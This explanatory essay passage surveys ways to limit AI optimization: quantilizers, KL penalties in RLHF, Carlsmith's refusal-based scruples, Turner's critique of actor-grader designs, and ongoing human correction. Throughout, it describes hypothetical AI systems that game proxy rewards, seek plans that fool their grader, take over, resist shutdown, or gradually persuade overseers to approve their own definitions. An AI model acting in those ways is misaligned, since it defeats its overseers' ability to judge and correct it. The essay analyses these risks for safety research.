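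Let D(a) be the probability of an action *a* under the trusted distribution, and let *q* be the total probability of the actions in the best fraction. The quantilizer chooses only from these actions and keeps their relative probabilities, so each probability is divided by *q* to make them add up to 1, giving D(a)/*q*. (An action on the borderline may get less.) Adding up the probabilities of the actions that lead to some event shows that the event becomes at most 1/*q* times as likely as under the trusted distribution.

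With *q* = 0.01, a disaster that had a probability of one in a million therefore has a probability of at most one in ten thousand. The probability reaches that limit if every disastrous action is in the top 1%. A maximizer would cause the disaster with certainty if a disastrous action had the highest score.

The same reasoning gives a limit on expected harm. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 has at most 10 times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, and one with *q* = 0.01 at most 100 times. The designers don't have to specify the harm, because the limit applies to every kind at once. This is useful for a concept like welfare, where they can't list every way a plan might go wrong.

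Quantilizing also makes incomplete patches more useful. Suppose the trusted distribution contains a million equally likely plans for making people happy, and the thousand highest-scoring plans are all bad, while the rest are acceptable. A maximizer chooses a bad plan. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 chooses at random from the 10,000 highest-scoring plans, so its chance of choosing a bad one is 10%. If the designers then write a patch that excludes 990 of the bad plans, the maximizer still chooses one of the ten they missed, but the quantilizer's chance of choosing a bad plan falls to about 0.1%.

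### What the guarantee leaves out

The limit is relative to the trusted distribution, so it gives little protection against bad actions that are already common there. If people routinely delete programs without asking whether they are conscious, a quantilizer that imitates people may do the same. It is better at avoiding plans that humans would almost never consider, such as altering everyone's brains. MIRI gives the example of an AI that lowers cancer rates by spreading another fatal illness. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if the plan has very low probability in the trusted distribution.

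A smaller *q* raises both the average proxy score and the possible harm. Suppose the proxy never underrates an action, and the trusted distribution's actions are worth 0.1 less than their proxy scores on average. The quantilizer's actions are then worth at most 0.1/*q* less than their proxy scores on average. The proxy scores in the table are invented.

| *q* | Average proxy score | Largest average hidden loss | Guaranteed average value |
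|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 5 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 18 | 100 | −82 |

The best guarantee in this example is at *q* = 0.1. To find it, the designers need an estimate of the average hidden loss, but they don't need to know which actions cause that loss.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what happens when the proxy can also underrate actions. If the underrating is limited, a guarantee of this kind still holds, but it is weaker. Suppose half of the trusted actions are worth 100 less than their proxy scores and half are worth 100 more. The average hidden loss is 0, so the proxy looks accurate. But if the overrated half has the higher scores, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 chooses only from that half and loses 100 every time. If the proxy can underrate and overrate actions by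 any amount, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty proxies. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for how far it leaned forward, and an agent trained to maximize the proxy fell over. In another, the proxy rewarded a car for being further to the right instead of for reaching the finish line, so the maximizing agent stayed on a hill. In the third, a pinball player could score highly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey assumed the designer would not want.

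The quantilizers did better than the maximizing agents on all three tasks by the true standard. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball. One possible reason for the weaker results is that the quantilizers had to learn from a sample of recorded attempts instead of the true distribution. The pinball sample had only 380 games, so the best 1% would be about four games.

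### Repeated use and difficult tasks

A small risk adds up if the system takes it often. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 independent actions is about 63%. If the system instead sampled directly from the trusted distribution, where the chance is 1 in a million per action, the total would be about 1%.

Designers can also lose the limit on a whole plan by applying it to each step separately. With *q* = 0.1, each step can become ten times as likely, so a sequence of ten steps can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. A quantilizer that picks a whole plan at once keeps the factor at ten, but it must then commit to a plan for every situation it might meet. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

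A quantilizer also achieves less than a maximizer on a difficult task. If only one human plan in a billion would cure a disease, *q* has to be around a billionth for the quantilizer to have a good chance of choosing it. The limit is then useless, because a one-in-a-million disaster could become certain. And if no human would ever think of the cure, its probability under the trusted distribution is 0, so the quantilizer can't choose it whatever the value of *q*.

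A system that looks for a good enough result might achieve it by building a maximizer. Taylor's proposal partly addresses this, because a quantilizer is unlikely to build a maximizer if the trusted distribution makes doing so very unlikely. This protection weakens as people delegate more of their work to maximizing AIs, because copying people would then include delegating to maximizers.

### Penalties for changing too much

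Chatbot developers commonly use a different method to keep a system close to a trusted starting point. During RLHF, they subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the trained model's behaviour departs from the original model's. They measure this departure with the *KL divergence*, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), where P(x) is the new probability of an answer x and Q(x) is the original one. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, from its trusted distribution.

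A quantilizer limits how much more likely any event can become, but a low KL divergence does not, because the divergence is an average. Suppose training raises the probability of one answer from one in a billion to one in a thousand. The answer becomes a million times as likely, but the divergence is only about 0.013, because the model still behaves as before 99.9% of the time. If the reward model mistakenly gives this answer a score of a million, the average score rises by about a thousand while the other answers stay the same.

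Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when such errors defeat the penalty. They treat the proxy reward as the sum of an answer's true value and an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential function, and *light-tailed* otherwise. They first prove that, if the original rewards are heavy-tailed, some change to the distribution can raise the average reward above any chosen level while keeping the KL divergence as close to zero as desired.

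The proof moves a small share of the answers above a high threshold *t*. If the share is 10/*t*, these answers add roughly 10 or more to the average reward. The table compares a heavy tail, where the original chance of a reward above *t* is 1/*t*³, with a light tail, where it is e^(−*t*).

| Threshold | Share of answers moved above it | Divergence with the heavy tail | Divergence with the light tail |
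|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10 |

With the heavy tail, the model can get the same increase in reward for an ever smaller penalty by producing worse errors less often. If the true values are light-tailed, the average true value then returns to roughly that of the original model. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization produces almost no gain in true value, which need not be a disaster. Other policies also score well, so training may not produce a low-divergence one.

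If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty leads to answers of arbitrarily high true value. Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for a system that picks at random among all options scoring above some threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the errors are heavy-tailed enough, raising the threshold eventually gives options no better than average, because errors produce nearly all the highest scores.

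They then examined two public reward models' scores for 30,000 random sequences of tokens, the units of text that language models process, and one model's scores for 16,000 sequences that a chatbot had generated. Most of the results looked light-tailed, though one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of about 13, so this was not an easy way around the penalty. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences and may have missed higher scores.

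A light tail isn't enough if the errors depend on the quality of the answer. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but scores mediocre ones sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Its errors average to zero at every level of quality. But if the errors are large enough, the highest scores will still come mostly from overrated mediocre answers. Kwa and colleagues think some dependence between error and quality explains why earlier experiments found over-optimization in reward models that now appear to be light-tailed. Later results from Wolf and colleagues fit this explanation, because their reward models became less accurate as the chatbot's answers moved further from the training examples. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

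Developers could rule out infinite errors by limiting how high or low the reward can go. This works when differences beyond the limits don't matter. But a share-trading system whose reward stops falling at a loss of £1 million has no incentive to avoid losing £1 billion once it expects to lose the first million.

### Rejecting dangerous actions

Quantilizers and KL penalties both rely on staying close to familiar behaviour. In his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, Carlsmith instead proposes relying mainly on an AI's motivation to reject dangerous actions. He accepts that a slightly wrong long-term goal could lead to a nearly worthless world if an AI optimized for it hard enough. He concludes that people should try to build an AI that follows instructions and refuses to go *rogue*, rather than one whose long-term goals have to survive such optimization. For him, going rogue includes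 taking over the world, resisting shutdown and preventing people from changing the AI's values.

Such an AI would treat honesty as a filter. It would reject any action that involves lying, even if refusing to lie now meant that it would tell five lies later. It would then choose among the remaining actions on other grounds, without trying to find the most honest one or minimize the number of lies in the world.

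In Carlsmith's comparison with image classifiers, a slightly wrong concept of a cat matters little for recognizing photographs of cats. It matters more if a system has to create the most cat-like image possible, because it then searches for the image that scores highest under its concept. He thinks refusing dangerous actions is more like recognizing cats, so an AI with a somewhat strange concept of honesty could still refuse to lie in all the situations that matter.

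Carlsmith illustrates this with an AI motivated by "schmonesty", a concept that gives the same verdicts as honesty during training but differs in some unusual cases. Two people can disagree about honesty in bizarre hypotheticals and still trust each other. Schmonesty makes an AI harder to predict, but it leads to disaster only if the two concepts differ in a case where the AI could do great harm. According to Carlsmith, people have argued that slightly wrong values are fragile under optimization, but nobody has made a similar case about slightly wrong reasons for refusing.

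An AI with a goal, unlike a classifier sorting ordinary photographs, may search for actions that its own filter fails to reject. Carlsmith accepts that people will want some AIs to pursue long-term goals, such as making money over ten years, and that such an AI might find the nearest unblocked strategy among the actions its scruples allow.

The risk depends heavily on how many dangerous routes an AI has to its goal. Suppose its filter rejects each one with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others. With ten routes, the chance that at least one gets through is about 1%. With a thousand, it is about 63%, and an AI that strongly prefers those routes will find any that gets through. In practice the filter's mistakes probably won't be independent, so it might miss a whole family of similar routes.

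For this reason Carlsmith also wants designers to limit what an AI can do. In his account, an AI weighs its wish for power against its satisfaction with the safe options, its reluctance to use certain methods and its fear of a failed attempt. Moderate scruples may be enough to keep it from taking over if that would be difficult, but even a slight wish for power could be decisive if there were thousands of easy ways to do it. He is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which could help people make later ones safe.

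The scruples must also have the right strength. If an AI dislikes lying only a little, it may decide that one lie is worth telling, but an absolute prohibition could make it too cautious to be useful. Carlsmith expects any workable constraint to have a finite weight, so the penalty for violating it could again be too small.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the intermediate stage to offer little reassurance about later stages. They argue that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations radically unlike its training because its intelligence would give it more options. Carlsmith replies that developers might raise an AI's abilities only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then train and test it at the new level before giving it more freedom. That would reduce the change it faces at any one time, although the first real opportunity to go rogue would still be new. He calls it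 "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives.

His argument is stronger for the concept of takeover than for those of person or welfare. People can often recognize an attempt to resist shutdown, and he thinks many of the most important kinds of rogue behaviour will be fairly easy to identify in advance. An AI that never resists correction could still delete conscious programs because neither it nor its designers recognized them as persons. But its designers could at least change its definition of a person when they learned of the mistake.

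### Searching for the plan an evaluator rates highest

Many proposals divide an AI into an *actor*, which suggests plans, and a *grader*, which rates them. The designers train the actor to find plans that the grader rates highly. If they want diamonds, for example, the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce.

The alignment researcher Alex Turner objects that an actor of this kind optimizes for high ratings rather than diamonds. It would choose a plan that produces no diamonds over one that produces a million if the first plan confused the grader into predicting a trillion. A more capable actor is better at finding such plans, even when the grader judges ordinary plans sensibly. The designers then have to correct the grader each time the actor fools it, so the patch cycle continues.

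Turner contrasts this with an agent that itself values diamonds. It uses its values to decide which plans to think about, and has no reason to look for plans that would fool it. If it understands that it can make mistakes, it has a reason to avoid them. Similarly, someone who loves their children doesn't search for whatever would most convince them that the children are happy. On this view, an agent doesn't need to be able to evaluate every conceivable plan correctly, because it isn't searching for the plan it would rate highest.

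The number of plans an agent considers also matters. An agent that considers three randomly chosen plans is much less likely to come across a rare one that fools the evaluator than an agent that searches ten million. But agents rarely choose plans at random, and a short list gives no protection if a powerful search produced it. The designers have to know how the agent came up with the three plans to know whether they are safe.

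Turner's objection leaves open how designers would give an AI the right values. An agent that sincerely values persons might have learned a concept of "person" that includes very simple programs. It wouldn't be trying to deceive anybody, and it wouldn't regard those programs as a loophole. If it tried to benefit as many persons as possible, it would fill a data centre with such programs. Removing the grader removes the incentive to fool it, but an agent that maximizes what its own concept refers to can still seek out extreme cases of that concept.

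Some tasks also make some form of grading hard to avoid. People can't show an AI how to cure a disease that nobody has cured, and they may not be able to run thousands of real trials. The AI then has to compare plans by predicting how well they would work, and an intensive search will tend to favor plans whose predictions are too optimistic.

### Correcting the system indefinitely

If people can keep correcting an AI, they can add a patch whenever they find a new problem, for as long as the system runs, so they don't need a final list. Yudkowsky's conditions for a happy ending to the heroin story describe an AI that permits this. He added that nobody should choose to begin by maximizing happiness and excluding bad methods one at a time.

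An open-ended process has a different risk from a finite list. Suppose people find one new kind of failure each month, and each has a 1% chance of causing irreversible harm before they correct it. The chance of avoiding such harm is about 89% over one year but only 30% over ten, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the risk from each new failure instead halves every year, the chance never falls below about 79%, however long the process lasts. Correction can therefore continue indefinitely with a reasonable chance of success only if failures become rarer or less dangerous quickly enough.

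For this to happen, people have to notice the failures, be able to reverse most of the harm, and know which verdict is right. The cases from earlier sections differ greatly in these respects.

| Case | Would people notice? | Could they reverse the harm? | Could they judge the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan to give people heroin | Yes, if the AI shows them its plans | Yes, before it acts; only partly afterwards | Yes |
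| Unhappy models of Fred that the AI deletes | Not from its outward behaviour | No | Only if they can tell which programs are conscious |
| A billion minds that want seven to be prime | Probably | Only by changing or deleting the minds | Theories of welfare disagree |

Checking plans in advance helps most in the first case, because the designers can reject the plan before anyone takes heroin. In the second case, the AI may run the models while it is still deciding which plan to propose, so a check on finished plans comes too late. In the third, delay would be valuable even if nobody could settle the question, since people can still create the minds later but can't easily undo their creation.

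The people who make the corrections also have to remain able to disapprove. An AI that altered everyone's brains might leave nobody who wanted to reverse the change. Slower influence could have a similar effect. For example, an AI could gradually persuade people that its companion programs were persons and then ask them to confirm its definition of a person. They might answer sincerely each time, and they would record fewer and fewer mistakes.

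Developers might also stop looking once the system seems to work. Arbital warns that developers with an incentive to remove visible problems from today's system may not produce one that stays safe when it becomes much more capable. A month without corrections is only weak evidence that the concept is now right, as it was with the patched AI that went back to doing chores. Developers therefore have to search for failures themselves, with methods that improve at least as fast as the AI does.
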